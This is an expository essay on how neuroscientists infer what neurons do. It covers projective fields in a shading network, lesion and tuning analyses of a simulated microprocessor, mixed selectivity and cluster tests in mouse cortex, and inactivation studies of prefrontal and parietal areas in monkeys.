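In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) had already shown that tracing a unit's connections could change how researchers interpret it. Since Hubel and Wiesel's work on the cat, most researchers had assumed that V1 cells with a preferred orientation detect the edges of objects. Lehky and Sejnowski trained a network to estimate how a surface curves using only the gradual changes of light and dark across it, a task that involved no edges.

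The curvature at a point on a surface depends on the direction of measurement. A cylinder, for example, is curved around its circumference and flat along its length. The largest and smallest values are called the principal curvatures, and their directions are always at right angles. The network had to compute both values and their orientation, wherever the light was coming from.

In *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, Sejnowski and Lehky (1987) describe how they trained a network to estimate the curvature and orientation of surfaces. They generated 2,000 images of smooth, matte surfaces without sharp boundaries, so that shading was the only cue. The images went to 122 input units with round receptive fields like those of cells in the retina. These fed 27 hidden units, which fed 24 output units, each assigned to a range of curvatures and orientations. A learning rule adjusted the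 connections slightly after every image to bring the outputs closer to the correct values. After about 40,000 presentations, the outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values, and the network could also handle new images.

Most of the hidden units developed oriented receptive fields like those of V1 cells. A physiologist who tested one with bars of light would find that it had a preferred angle and could reasonably describe it as a bar or edge detector, even though the network never needed to detect edges.

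Sejnowski and Lehky used the hidden units' connections to the output units to work out what the hidden units did. Some had different effects on outputs assigned to different orientations, so they supplied information about the direction in which the surface curved most. Others distinguished convex surfaces from concave ones and supplied little information about orientation. A few, with round receptive fields, helped to distinguish the larger curvature from the smaller.

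Lehky and Sejnowski called a unit's connections to the next stage its projective field, by analogy with the receptive field. A little algebra shows why the receptive field is not enough. If a hidden unit receives inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, its activity is

h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

where the w's are the weights of its incoming connections and f is a fixed function. It then adds v_j × h to the total input of output unit j, where v_j is the weight of the connection between them. To measure tuning, an experimenter varies the x's and records h. This depends only on the incoming weights, and v_j does not come into it. Two units with identical incoming weights have identical tuning curves, even if one excites the output for convex surfaces and the other inhibits it.

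A projective field is also not enough on its own. It shows which units a cell influences, but the receptive field is needed to know when. Sejnowski and Lehky could interpret the connections only because they had decided in advance what each output unit stood for. In the cortex, a cell's targets are mostly other cells whose functions are also unknown, so tracing its connections raises the same question about those cells. The method should work best near the muscles, where the effect of the final stage is plain. Even in this small network, Sejnowski and Lehky noted that some hidden units had irregular receptive fields and might work in combinations that studying one unit at a time would not reveal.

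The network shows that the responses on which the edge-detector interpretation rested are equally compatible with another function. It doesn't show that V1 cells measure curvature, and its makers suggested testing real cells with curved surfaces to find out. People get only a rough idea of curvature from local shading and also rely on outlines.

### Recording from a microprocessor

If outgoing connections are the missing information, a complete wiring diagram should help a great deal. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) had one for the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches, were connected. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run the original games.

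Electrical engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch other parts on and off. These parts include registers, which hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit, which combines them. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead towards this description. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours and simulated ten seconds of each. The simulation had no working controls, so each behaviour consisted of the game starting up.

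To measure tuning, Jonas and Kording counted each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike, then plotted its spike rate during *Space Invaders* against the brightness of the pixel most recently sent to the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned. Some had a single preferred brightness, as a V1 cell has a preferred orientation, and others had more complicated tuning curves. Jonas and Kording show five examples and know from the chip's design that none is directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. They think the tuning probably arose because both brightness and transistor activity changed as the game moved from one stage to another.

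For the lesions, they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each of the three games still produced its first picture. All three did after 1,565 of the lesions (45%). Another 1,560 lesions (44%) stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. (These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) A neuroscientist might be tempted to call the transistors whose loss stopped only *Donkey Kong* "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

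Jonas and Kording call that conclusion grossly misleading, because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that are not specific to any game. Suppose only *Donkey Kong* uses a certain instruction while it starts up. A transistor needed for that instruction would appear specific to *Donkey Kong* until someone tried a fourth game that used the instruction too. The lesions showed that a transistor was relevant, in the sense that a game could not start with it disabled, but they did not show what the transistor does. Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been far more informative if they had controlled which code the chip was running, for instance by making it repeat one arithmetical operation.

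The counts also depend on how the lesions were made and scored. Each lesion forced a transistor's input high, which left it permanently on instead of removing it. A transistor stuck on can disrupt circuits that would have worked without it, so some of the 1,560 may not be essential. Some of the 1,565 apparently harmless lesions might also have caused problems after the first picture.

The wiring diagram was of limited help. An algorithm that sorted the transistors in one region of the chip by their connections found meaningful groups. One contained the transistors that store information from one clock tick to the next, and another controlled how three registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. Jonas and Kording still considered this nowhere near an understanding of how the processor works. They also found patterns in the combined activity of all the transistors, including some that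 followed the chip's clock and one that followed its switching between reading and writing memory. These signals are real and important, but finding them did not explain how the chip computes.

This standard is demanding, since finding the clock and the transistors that store information would count as progress in most laboratories. Jonas and Kording accept that such results could guide further experiments. They also say that knowing that processors contain adders would have helped, because they could then have searched for one. The tuning curves are a worse failure because they suggested a function that the transistors do not have.

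### Whether it matters that a chip is not a brain

Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes the microprocessor paper as controversial. An obvious objection is that the brain and the chip may be too different to compare. Neurons are far slower than transistors, work in parallel on a much larger scale and have several orders of magnitude more inputs. The brain also evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years. Jonas and Kording agree that readers should be sceptical about generalising from one to the other, but argue that many of the differences make the chip easier to study. It has one type of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It also behaves identically every time, and an experimenter can observe and change any part of it. They therefore argue that there is little reason to expect a method that fails on the chip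 to work on the brain.

Tuning may reveal more about function in a brain than in a processor. A processor uses the same adder for every program, and the numbers passing through it may stand for a game's score at one moment and a position on the screen at the next. Most of its transistors therefore have no lasting relation to anything in the game, whereas a cell in V1 keeps responding to the same patch of the retina. Jonas and Kording concede that tuning curves may be more justified in the brain because its areas are more specialised, but they suspect that this specialisation is partly an illusion because the cells within an area vary so much.

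The tuning experiment was also weaker than a good physiological one. Hubel and Wiesel turned the slit of light themselves, while Jonas and Kording had to use the brightness the game produced, which varied along with other things. Varying the brightness independently would probably have exposed some of the false tuning, so the chip is poor evidence about how often tuning misleads physiologists. A lesion that has no effect, however, is even harder to interpret in an animal than in the chip, because other parts of a brain can take over from a damaged region, which the chip's circuits cannot do.

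The objection is much weaker against the networks for shading and eye movements. Their units are graded rather than on or off and combine many inputs, and their connections were learned rather than designed. Robinson and R. D. Tomlinson also reported cells with mixed velocity commands in monkeys in 1984, five years before Robinson and Anastasio published the network that reproduced them. This is evidence against the suspicion that the training method gave the eye-movement network untidy hidden units that a real brain would avoid.

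## Whether neurons sort into functional populations

Each hidden unit in Robinson's eye-movement network carried its own mixture of signals, so nobody could have sorted the units into a pursuit group and a saccade group. The third step in inferring neurons' roles from their responses is to treat neurons that respond alike as a population with a particular role. This step assumes that neurons sort into groups and that the members of a group share a function.

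Researchers disagree about whether such groups exist. Lorenzo Posani, a neuroscientist then at Columbia University, co-organised a session on the question at a 2023 conference and was surprised by how vehement the discussion was, according to *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* in The Transmitter. He attributes the dispute to laboratories having studied different animals, brain regions and tasks, often with conflicting results, according to *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades* from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute.

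### Mixed selectivity and categories

Suppose an animal sees a shape that is either red or black and either a circle or a square. Let c be +1 for red and −1 for black, and let s be +1 for a circle and −1 for a square. Any neuron's average response to the four objects then has the form

r = r₀ + a·c + b·s + d·c·s

A neuron has pure selectivity for colour if a is its only nonzero coefficient apart from the baseline r₀. If a and b are both nonzero but d is zero, the neuron has linear mixed selectivity, and a change of colour alters its firing by the same amount whatever the shape. If d is nonzero, the neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity, and the effect of colour depends on the shape. For example, a neuron that fires at a rate of 1 to red circles and 0 to everything else has nonlinear mixed selectivity, with all four coefficients equal to 1/4.

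A neuron's response profile is a list of its coefficients or of its responses to each condition. Each neuron can be plotted as a point in a space with one axis for each entry in the profile. (Activity space instead has one axis for each neuron.) Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, call a representation categorical if the points form separate clusters.

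A categorical population can consist entirely of mixed neurons. If half the neurons have the profile c + s and the other half c − s, they form two tight clusters, but none of them is a colour cell or a shape cell. As with the mixed cells that control the eyes, a downstream neuron can still recover either variable, by adding the two signals to get 2c or subtracting them to get 2s. With enough neurons, both variables can also be recovered when each neuron has its own random combination of a and b, which produces no clusters. Colour and shape can therefore be available to the rest of the brain without specialised groups of neurons.

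### A judgement that needs a combination

Now suppose the animal has to respond to a red circle or a black square, but not to a red square or a black circle. This is an exclusive-or problem, and neither colour nor shape alone gives any clue to the answer. Suppose a downstream neuron receives signals from a pure colour cell and a pure shape cell and fires when their weighted sum exceeds a threshold θ. It would have to satisfy four conditions:

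red circle: w₁ + w₂ > θ

black square: −w₁ − w₂ > θ

red square: w₁ − w₂ ≤ θ

black circle: −w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the first two lines gives 0 > 2θ, so the threshold must be negative, but adding the last two gives 0 ≤ 2θ, so no choice of weights can satisfy every line. Adding more pure cells or linear mixed cells would not help, because any weighted sum of them still has the form w₁c + w₂s plus a constant.

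One extra cell solves the problem. Let u be the neuron that fires only to red circles, and give the three cells weights of −1, −1 and 4:

| | c | s | u | −c − s + 4u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Black square | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Red square | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Black circle | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 1 now gives the right answer every time. With u silenced, the downstream neuron still gets the black square right from the two pure cells, and its only error is on the red circle. The three cells form a functional population for this judgement even though their response profiles all differ.

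In activity space, the two pure cells place the four objects at the corners of a square, and no straight line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. Adding the cell u lifts one corner out of the plane, and a flat surface can then separate any two objects from the other two.

Shattering dimensionality measures this kind of flexibility. It is the fraction of possible divisions of the conditions into two equal groups that a linear readout can separate. Four objects can be divided into pairs in three ways: by colour, by shape, and by the exclusive-or rule. A linear readout of the two pure cells can separate two of these divisions, so the score is 0.67. Adding u raises it to 1. Real neurons are noisy, so experimenters train a linear decoder on some trials and count a division as separable if the decoder is accurate enough on the rest.

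The extra flexibility can make generalisation harder. A readout trained only on circles to tell red from black might rely on u, which fires to red circles but not black ones. It would then classify a red square as black. The pure colour cell would have worked for both shapes. Posani and colleagues note that a representation can combine flexibility with generalisation. This one does if the readout uses the colour cell for colour.

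Monkeys seem to use nonlinear mixing for problems of this type. In *Distributed functions of prefrontal and parietal cortices during sequential categorical decisions* (Zhou, Rosen and colleagues, 2021), monkeys saw two stimuli in succession and judged whether they belonged to the same category, which is an exclusive-or judgement. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which appeared to lead the decision, combined the visible stimulus with the remembered one more nonlinearly than neurons in LIP, a parietal area that seemed more involved in evaluating the stimuli. The Transmitter also describes earlier work from the laboratory of Stefano Fusi, one of Posani's co-authors, in which the dimensionality of monkeys' neural activity fell when they made mistakes on a memory task. Both results fit the idea that the animals use the combined signals, but they are correlations. A lapse of attention, for example,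 might cause both the mistakes and the fall in dimensionality.

### Telling a cluster from a cloud

A clustering algorithm will divide any set of response profiles into groups. K-means, for example, picks k centres and assigns each profile to the nearest, moving the centres until the groups are as compact as it can make them. It does this even when the profiles don't form distinct clusters, so the result needs a measure of quality.

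Posani and colleagues used the silhouette score. For each neuron i, let aᵢ be its average distance from the other neurons in its own cluster, and bᵢ its average distance from the neurons in the nearest other cluster. Then

silhouette score = average of (bᵢ − aᵢ) / max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

A neuron at an average distance of 2 from its own cluster and 5 from the next scores 0.6, and one equally far from both scores 0. They tried every number of clusters from 3 to 20 and kept the number with the best score.

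The score also depends on the shape of the cloud. A long, thin cloud can score well when the algorithm chops it into segments, although there are no gaps between them. A comparison therefore needs artificial data with the same overall shape but no clusters. Posani and colleagues drew artificial neurons from a single Gaussian distribution, matching the real neurons in number, mean and covariance (the spread of the cloud in each direction). They clustered these in the same way, repeated the process 100 times, and calculated how unusual the real score was:

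z = (real score − average artificial score) / standard deviation of the artificial scores

A high z means a single Gaussian cloud describes the neurons poorly. This usually suggests clusters, but a lopsided or star-shaped cloud might also produce it. A low z is weaker evidence against clusters than a high z is for them, since noise can blur two groups into one and a small sample can miss a real gap.

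Earlier tests of this kind had reached different conclusions. David Raposo, Matthew Kaufman and Anne Churchland (2014) recorded from the posterior parietal cortex of rats that were making decisions about sights and sounds. They found no categories of neurons, and each neuron seemed to encode a random mixture of the task's variables. They suggested that one population could serve several purposes if the rest of the brain decoded its activity differently depending on the animal's needs.

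By contrast, Junya Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) found that neurons in the rat orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area involved in valuing outcomes, fell into distinct groups. The rats made decisions that combined a perceptual judgement with the expected reward, and each group's profile matched a variable in a model of their choices, such as confidence. David Hocker and colleagues (2021) also reported subpopulations in this area.

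Both findings could be correct, since the regions and the tasks were different. Settling the matter requires many regions, one task and one test.

### Forty-three regions of the mouse cortex

Posani and colleagues made this comparison using recordings from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose members train mice on the same task and pool the results. A visual stimulus appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel to bring it to the centre and earn a drop of water. The stimulus appears on one side 80% of the time for a block of trials, and then the more likely side switches. The 2024 preprint covers 13,733 neurons from 43 cortical regions. *Nature* published the final paper, *Rarely categorical, highly separable representations along the cortical hierarchy*, on 15 July 2026, according to SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More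 Flexible*.

In the preprint, Posani and colleagues predicted each neuron's firing from eight variables: the block, the side and contrast of the stimulus, the mouse's choice, the outcome, the speed of the wheel, whisking and licking. This gave each neuron eight numbers, one for its sensitivity to each variable. On average, the predictions accounted for only 16% of the variation in a neuron's firing. Posani and colleagues kept only the neurons for which the eight variables improved the prediction by a minimum amount, and tested for clusters only in regions with at least 50 of these neurons. Fewer than half of the 43 regions qualified, so the study's evidence about specialised groups covers much less of the cortex than the total of 43 suggests.

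Three regions had significant clusters: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and the forelimb area of the primary touch cortex. Sorting neurons in the anterior cingulate, a prefrontal region, also produced what looked like one group driven by whisking and another driven by the side of the stimulus and the choice. These clusters were not significant, because artificial data drawn from a single Gaussian cloud produced equally good ones.

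The preprint's clusters in the primary sensory areas are less tidy than Columbia's Zuckerman Institute implies when it describes the neurons there as specialised. In the visual cortex, two clusters tracked the block, two tracked whisking, and one combined the side and contrast of the stimulus with the mouse's choice. Whisking and reward contributed most to the clusters in the auditory cortex. Neurons in the same cluster responded similarly in one task, but the clusters don't correspond to textbook specialists such as vertical-edge detectors. Posani and colleagues also say that the clusters were not well separated.

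The clusters became weaker from sensory to cognitive regions of the cortex. A region's position along this path, ranked by anatomical connections, had a correlation of −0.63 with its z score. The correlation was −0.62 in a second analysis that used average firing rates in 16 combinations of conditions instead of the eight sensitivities.

Clusters reappeared when Posani and colleagues pooled regions that had none of their own. They found strong clustering across the regions involved in touch and movement (z of about 7) and across a set of regions near the midline (z of about 5), but none across the prefrontal regions. Pooling all the unclustered regions of the cortex also produced clusters. Posani compares this to a map of voters' opinions, in which whole districts lean one way but any one street is mixed. An experimenter who recorded from two neighbouring regions without knowing where the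 border was might therefore mistake the two regions for two functional populations.

### What diversity allows

Clusters limit how many independent patterns a population can produce. If every neuron in a cluster responded identically, a population with k clusters would behave like k large neurons, however many cells it contained. Posani and colleagues extended this argument to clusters whose members differ from one another. They measured dimensionality by the participation ratio,

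PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance of the average responses along the i-th principal direction in activity space. If the variance is equal in three directions and zero in the rest, PR is 3, and if it is all in one direction, PR is 1. For M conditions and k randomly placed clusters, each with internal spread σ, the highest value is

PR_max = M·k(1 + σ²)² / (1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²)

With 16 conditions and four perfectly tight clusters, the formula gives a participation ratio of about 3. If the spread within each cluster equals the spread between clusters (σ = 1), it gives about 7.8. In the recordings, the participation ratio rose towards the cognitive end of the cortex, and the formula predicted its value in each region fairly well (a correlation of 0.72).

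To measure shattering dimensionality, Posani and colleagues first merged any of the 16 conditions that a decoder could not tell apart in a given region. This left from 5 conditions in the touch area for the nose to 16 in the secondary motor cortex. They then split the remaining conditions in half at random 200 times and counted how often a linear decoder could separate the two halves with an accuracy of about two-thirds or better. It succeeded for roughly 90% or more of the splits in nearly every region, even the primary sensory areas with clusters.

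In the talk abstract *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy*, Posani (2026) concludes that cortical circuits favour diversity over categories and that this supports flexible computation. The measurements support the first claim better than the second. Separability was close to its maximum with or without clusters, so the absence of clusters can't distinguish flexible regions from inflexible ones. The maximum also depends on how many conditions a region encodes, because conditions it could not distinguish had already been merged. The nose area can divide its conditions in almost any way, but it has only five, while the motor area has 16.

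High separability may not need a special explanation either. Posani and colleagues point out that networks with random nonlinear connections tend to have high-dimensional activity. Anne Churchland, who helped to produce the recordings, told The Transmitter that a less structured brain is easier to organise, because axons don't need to find precise targets. Diversity might therefore be the cortex's default, as well as useful. High separability doesn't establish that the mice use this diversity, since the experimenters supplied the decoder and the task required very few of the divisions it learned to make.

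### When a task requires separate groups

The mice had practised one fairly simple task until they made few mistakes, and Posani and colleagues regard this as their study's main limitation. An animal that had to switch between several tasks might have specialised neurons that a single task doesn't reveal.

Alexis Dubreuil, Adrian Valente and colleagues (2022) provide the best reason to expect functional populations. They trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back on one another, on several tasks from neuroscience experiments. They then described each unit by its connections and replaced all the units with new ones drawn at random from a single Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance, which removed any specialised groups. The networks with redrawn units still worked on simple tasks, such as judging one property of a stimulus. On tasks that required a flexible response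 to the same input, they failed until the new units were drawn from several distributions.

The comparison resembles the one Posani and colleagues later made with response profiles, but it is much more informative about function because it tests whether a network can work without its groups. A high silhouette score shows only that groups exist. In one of the harder tasks, the network received a stimulus with two properties and a cue showing which to report. It solved the task with separate groups for the two properties, and the cue made the group for the irrelevant property less responsive. Silencing one group should therefore impair performance on one version of the task but not on the other, which experimenters could test in animals.

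This result is about the solutions open to one type of network, so a brain with other kinds of nonlinearity might not need groups for the same tasks. Posani and colleagues also discuss theoretical work that argues for specialisation more generally, because under certain assumptions separate groups can do the same computations as mixed neurons with less energy and fewer connections. However, Posani and colleagues suggest that the saving may be too small to matter compared with the energy the brain uses anyway.

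Recordings from animals confirm that the task affects how specialised neurons appear. *Rules warp feature encoding in decision-making circuits* compares decisions that followed a rule about colour or shape with other decisions by the same animals. The same neurons were closer to pure selectivity when a rule made only one feature matter. An index of their tuning to particular combinations of colour and shape, relative to colour or shape alone, fell from 1.64 to 0.83 in the orbitofrontal cortex. In the two parts of the striatum, a deeper structure, it fell from 1.23 to 0.80 and from 1.37 to 0.88.

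This supports the argument that one task can hide specialisation, but it also weakens the idea of a fixed population. If a neuron looks like a colour cell under one rule and a red-circle cell otherwise, its profile describes its role in the current task, and an experimenter would have to regroup the neurons whenever the task changed.

A more demanding task can also separate two functions without separating the neurons. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) trained monkeys to make one eye movement to report that they had reached a decision and a later one to report what they had decided. The parietal cortex then contained distinct but coordinated representations. *Abstract deliberation by visuomotor neurons in prefrontal cortex* describes the same neurons as involved in both judging a stimulus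 and planning the response, but representing the two in separate patterns of joint activity.

### Groups that responses do not show

Biologists can also sort neurons by the genes they express or by where their axons go. These classifications do not depend on any task and can separate neurons with identical response profiles, such as an excitatory cell and an inhibitory one that a clustering test would group together.

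Posani and colleagues expected that different types of neuron might form clusters, but most regions had none. Perhaps a neuron's type has little effect on its responses to task variables, or perhaps the types themselves vary continuously, without sharp boundaries. They cite a study of inhibitory neurons in the mouse visual cortex by Stéphane Bugeon and colleagues (2022), which measured the cells' activity and their expression of 72 genes. A neuron's position along a continuous genetic scale predicted how its activity changed with the animal's behavioural state. A test for separate clusters could easily have missed this relationship.

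Christine Khoury, Caroline Runyan and a colleague imaged neurons that contain somatostatin, a molecule that marks one type of inhibitory cell, in the auditory and posterior parietal cortex of mice. Newswise's *Somatostatin neurons cooperate in the cerebral cortex* reports that when some of these cells became active, others nearby tended to as well, and that this coordination extended farther in the parietal cortex. Cells that share a genetic marker therefore tended to be active together, including in the region where Raposo and colleagues had found no categories in rats. The coordination could still have a common cause, such as a shared input, so the result doesn't establish what the cells do as a group.

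An axon's destination is closer to function, because it determines which neurons a cell can influence directly. Hirokawa and colleagues identified the orbitofrontal neurons that project to the striatum and found that they carried a sustained signal for one variable, the overall value the rat expected from its choice. Shared connections and a distinctive response together are stronger evidence for a functional population than either alone. The International Brain Laboratory's recordings in mice did not show where each axon went, so a region whose neurons formed a single cloud in that data could still contain several populations, each sending its own random mixture of signals to a different part of the brain.

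## Task-related activity that the behaviour does not need

Even if experimenters find a group of neurons that respond alike and send their axons to the same place, the animal may not use that group in the task. Physiologists usually infer from task-related responses that it does. One way to test this inference is to record from a single area during tasks that depend on it and tasks that don't.

### Four tasks in one area of the prefrontal cortex

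In *Non-necessary neural activity in the primate cortex*, Tremblay, Testard and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in two macaques. They recorded from area 8A while the monkeys performed four cognitive tasks. This part of the prefrontal cortex helps an animal select between competing stimuli according to learned rules. Over 40 sessions, the team recorded an average of 166 units per session in one monkey and 134 in the other. The monkeys got more than 80% of trials right.

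Earlier researchers had tested monkeys with lesions of this area on all four tasks, and the lesions impaired only one. In the talk abstract *Epiphenomenal neural activity in the primate cortex*, Tremblay describes this evidence as double dissociations, in which damage to one area impairs one task and spares another, while damage to a second area does the reverse. The spared task therefore cannot simply be the easier one, because both lesions should spare an easier task.

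Tuning was as common and as strong in the three tasks that did not depend on the area as in the one that did, so it did not indicate which task needed the area. This was true both of single neurons and of groups of neurons recorded together. Tremblay tried the four most common methods of analysing single neurons and got the same result with each. Differences between monkeys or electrode positions can't explain this, because the data for all four tasks came from the same implants in the same animals.

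Bayes' rule shows what this does to the usual inference:

odds that the task needs the area, after finding tuning = odds before × P(tuning | needed) / P(tuning | not needed)

Suppose an experimenter starts with a 25% probability (odds of 1 to 3) that a task needs a given area. If tuning were three times as likely in areas the task needs as in areas it doesn't, finding tuning would raise the probability to 50% (odds of 1 to 1). If tuning is equally likely in both, finding it leaves the probability at 25%.

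One area and four chosen tasks are too few to estimate that ratio for the whole cortex. Tremblay concludes that the chance of observing activity without a functional role is high in primate cortex, but the prefrontal cortex may be an unusually bad case because it receives signals from so many other areas. The early visual cortex should be less prone to this problem. Zhang and Zador (2023) recorded from V1 in rats during one task that depended on vision and another that did not. They decoded the stimulus, the rat's choice, the outcome, and the choice and outcome of the previous trial. None of these was significantly easier to decode in the visual task. This suggests that the prefrontal result is not peculiar to one area, although it doesn't show that the two tasks produced equal signals, and V1 might still be involved in some way in a task that doesn't depend on vision.

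### What lesions in other animals can show

The lesions and the recordings came from different monkeys, which limits the conclusion. A monkey with a lesion has time to recover before testing, so the rest of its brain may learn to do without the missing area. The monkeys in the recording study had an intact area 8A and might have used it in all four tasks.

Small changes to a task can also alter the effect of a lesion. In *Unilateral Prefrontal Lesions Impair Memory-Guided Comparisons of Contralateral Visual Motion*, Pasternak, Lui and Spinelli (2015) damaged monkeys' lateral prefrontal cortex, the larger region that contains area 8A, on one side of the brain. The monkeys became worse at comparing moving patterns from memory when the patterns appeared on the side of the visual field opposite the lesion. Finding that a lesion has no effect on one memory task therefore can't establish that short-term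 memory in general doesn't need the region.

The study has circulated under two titles that make different claims. "Non-necessary" means that the behaviour can do without the activity, which is what a lesion tests. "Epiphenomenal" is a stronger claim, that the activity has no effect on the behaviour at all, and lesions in other animals can't establish that. Sébastien Tremblay's staff page at Université Laval, whose newest publication is from April 2024, uses the stronger title and lists the study only as a preprint.

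The result still counts against the usual inference from tuning to function. Even if the monkeys made some use of area 8A in all four tasks, the lesions show that one task depended on it far more than the others did, and the tuning did not reveal this difference. A decisive experiment would silence the area for about an hour in the same monkeys whose neurons were recorded and test them on all four tasks.

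### Silencing the areas that follow a decision about motion

Several laboratories have combined recording with temporary silencing in the moving-dots task that Britten and colleagues used. A common account of such decisions has the brain add up the evidence as it arrives:

x(t) = x(t − 1) + e(t)

Here e(t) is the latest evidence, positive for rightward motion and negative for leftward, and x(t) is the running total. The monkey looks right if the total ends up positive. Neurons in MT respond to the motion present at each moment, so their activity resembles e. In the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), many neurons gradually raise or lower their firing as the evidence accumulates, so their activity resembles x. Anyone using recordings to find where the decision is formed would choose LIP.

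In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (2016), Leor Katz and colleagues recorded from areas MT and LIP while monkeys judged motion, and then inactivated each area with a drug. Fluctuations in the firing of LIP neurons correlated strongly with the monkeys' choices, and those of MT neurons only weakly. Yet inactivating MT made the monkeys much worse at judging the motion, while inactivating LIP had no measurable effect on their judgements. Inactivating LIP did affect which target they looked at in a separate task where they could choose freely, so the drug was evidently working.

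The strength of choice-related activity can also differ between animals that perform equally well. In *Dissociation of choice formation and choice-correlated activity in macaque visual cortex*, Goris, Ziemba and colleagues (2017) trained two monkeys to distinguish small differences in orientation and recorded from V1 and neighbouring V2. Both monkeys were good at the task and had neurons sensitive to the differences, but only one had activity that correlated with its choices. The other monkey presumably also used its visual cortex to judge orientation, even though the recorded activity did not correlate with its choices.

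### An effect that faded while the neurons stayed silent

Katz's result seemed to show that LIP's decision signals were a by-product. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, suspected that other parts of the brain had compensated for the loss of LIP activity, and designed an experiment to detect this compensation.

Jeurissen and colleagues began by mapping LIP in four monkeys. In each, they looked for neurons that kept firing while the animal remembered where it was about to look, since these are the neurons whose activity follows the accumulating evidence. The neurons occupied a strip 6 to 10 millimetres long and 3 to 7 millimetres deep, so a single small injection would miss much of it. They then inactivated LIP in only one hemisphere. Three monkeys received several injections of muscimol, a drug that silences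 neurons by activating their receptors for an inhibitory transmitter. In the fourth, the researchers used a virus to make neurons in the area produce an artificial receptor, then inhibited those neurons with a drug that acts on it.

Two of the monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets, one on each side, had appeared first. In the first 100 trials after inactivation, all four chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area less often than before, at nearly every level of difficulty. In the sessions with a clear bias, the monkeys at first got only about 60% of trials right when the correct target was on that side, compared with 80% to 100% when it was on the other.

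The bias then faded, and in most sessions it had almost gone by the 500th trial. In the three monkeys given muscimol, it also started smaller in later sessions. The fourth monkey received different doses on different days, which may have hidden any such trend. Electrodes near the injection sites confirmed that the neurons were still silent. At the end of the experiment, two of the monkeys were given a choice between treats on the left and right, and they still strongly preferred the side served by the intact hemisphere. The monkeys had therefore learned to compensate during the task for an inactivation that still affected their behaviour outside it.

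A small model shows how a brain could do this without recovering any of the lost signal. Let L be the activity of an area in the left hemisphere that favours the target on the right, and R the activity of its counterpart in the right hemisphere, which favours the target on the left. For evidence e, which is positive when it points right,

L = 10 + e

R = 10 − e

The animal looks to the right when L − R is greater than a criterion k. Normally k is 0 and L − R is 2e, so it looks right whenever the evidence e points right (e > 0). With L silenced, the difference becomes e − 10, and the animal looks right only when e is greater than 10. Almost all its mistakes are now missed targets on the right. If it learns from them to lower k to −10, it will again look right whenever e is positive, even though L is still silent.

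If L and R have independent noise of the same size, silencing L still impairs performance somewhat. It halves the signal, from 2e to e, but also removes one of the two sources of noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls by about 29%. An experimenter could easily miss this drop in an animal whose performance varies. Yet L supplied half of the signal in the intact brain, so it was relevant to the behaviour in the strict sense.

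The absence of a lasting deficit shows only that the rest of the brain can replace the area, perhaps after practice. It does not show what the area was doing before it was silenced. Averaging over a session makes the problem worse by obscuring the initial deficit. If silencing an area lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points at first and the loss shrinks steadily to zero by trial 500, the average loss over 1,000 trials is under 4 points.

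Jeurissen and colleagues did not identify what compensated. The candidates include LIP in the other hemisphere, other areas that take part in such decisions, and any neurons in the treated LIP that the drug did not affect.

### How far compensation explains the null result

Katz and colleagues argued that their results counted against several forms of compensation. The absence of an effect was stable across trials and sessions, with no early deficit that later faded, and it persisted when the stimulus and target positions changed.

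Jeurissen and colleagues reply that they inactivated about 1.5 times as much cortex as Katz's team had. If Katz's team silenced only some of the relevant neurons, the initial effect would have been weaker, and neighbouring neurons could have compensated sooner. They also cite work by Christopher Fetsch and colleagues (2018), who suppressed neurons in MT with light and found signs of compensation within a single trial. And they suggest that conspicuous moving elements in Katz's display may have discouraged the monkeys from accumulating evidence over time, which would leave little reason to expect LIP to matter.

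These explanations are reasonable, but each was proposed after the null result to account for it. Compensation that is complete on the first trial leaves no trace in the choices, so anyone who believes an area is involved can always appeal to it. The fading bias is better evidence because it shows compensation taking place.

It is less clear that LIP contributes what its activity suggests. Silencing the area made the monkeys reluctant to choose one side, but their eye movements were normal, so they did not simply have trouble looking that way. If LIP added up the evidence about motion, silencing it might also make them worse at telling weak leftward motion from weak rightward motion, but Jeurissen and colleagues found no consistent loss of this kind. They point out that the intact LIP in the other hemisphere represents evidence for both options, so silencing LIP in one hemisphere should mainly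 produce a bias, as the small model also predicts. But silencing would also produce a bias if LIP only gave more weight to targets on one side and received the accumulated evidence from elsewhere. They compare the effect to partial hemineglect, the tendency of some patients with brain damage to ignore one side of space.

The experiment therefore shows that LIP has some role in these decisions, but does not confirm the role that physiologists had inferred from its firing. It also weakens the lesion evidence about area 8A, because a brain that can adjust within a few hundred trials may also have adjusted in the much longer time after surgery.

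### Movements that nobody asked for

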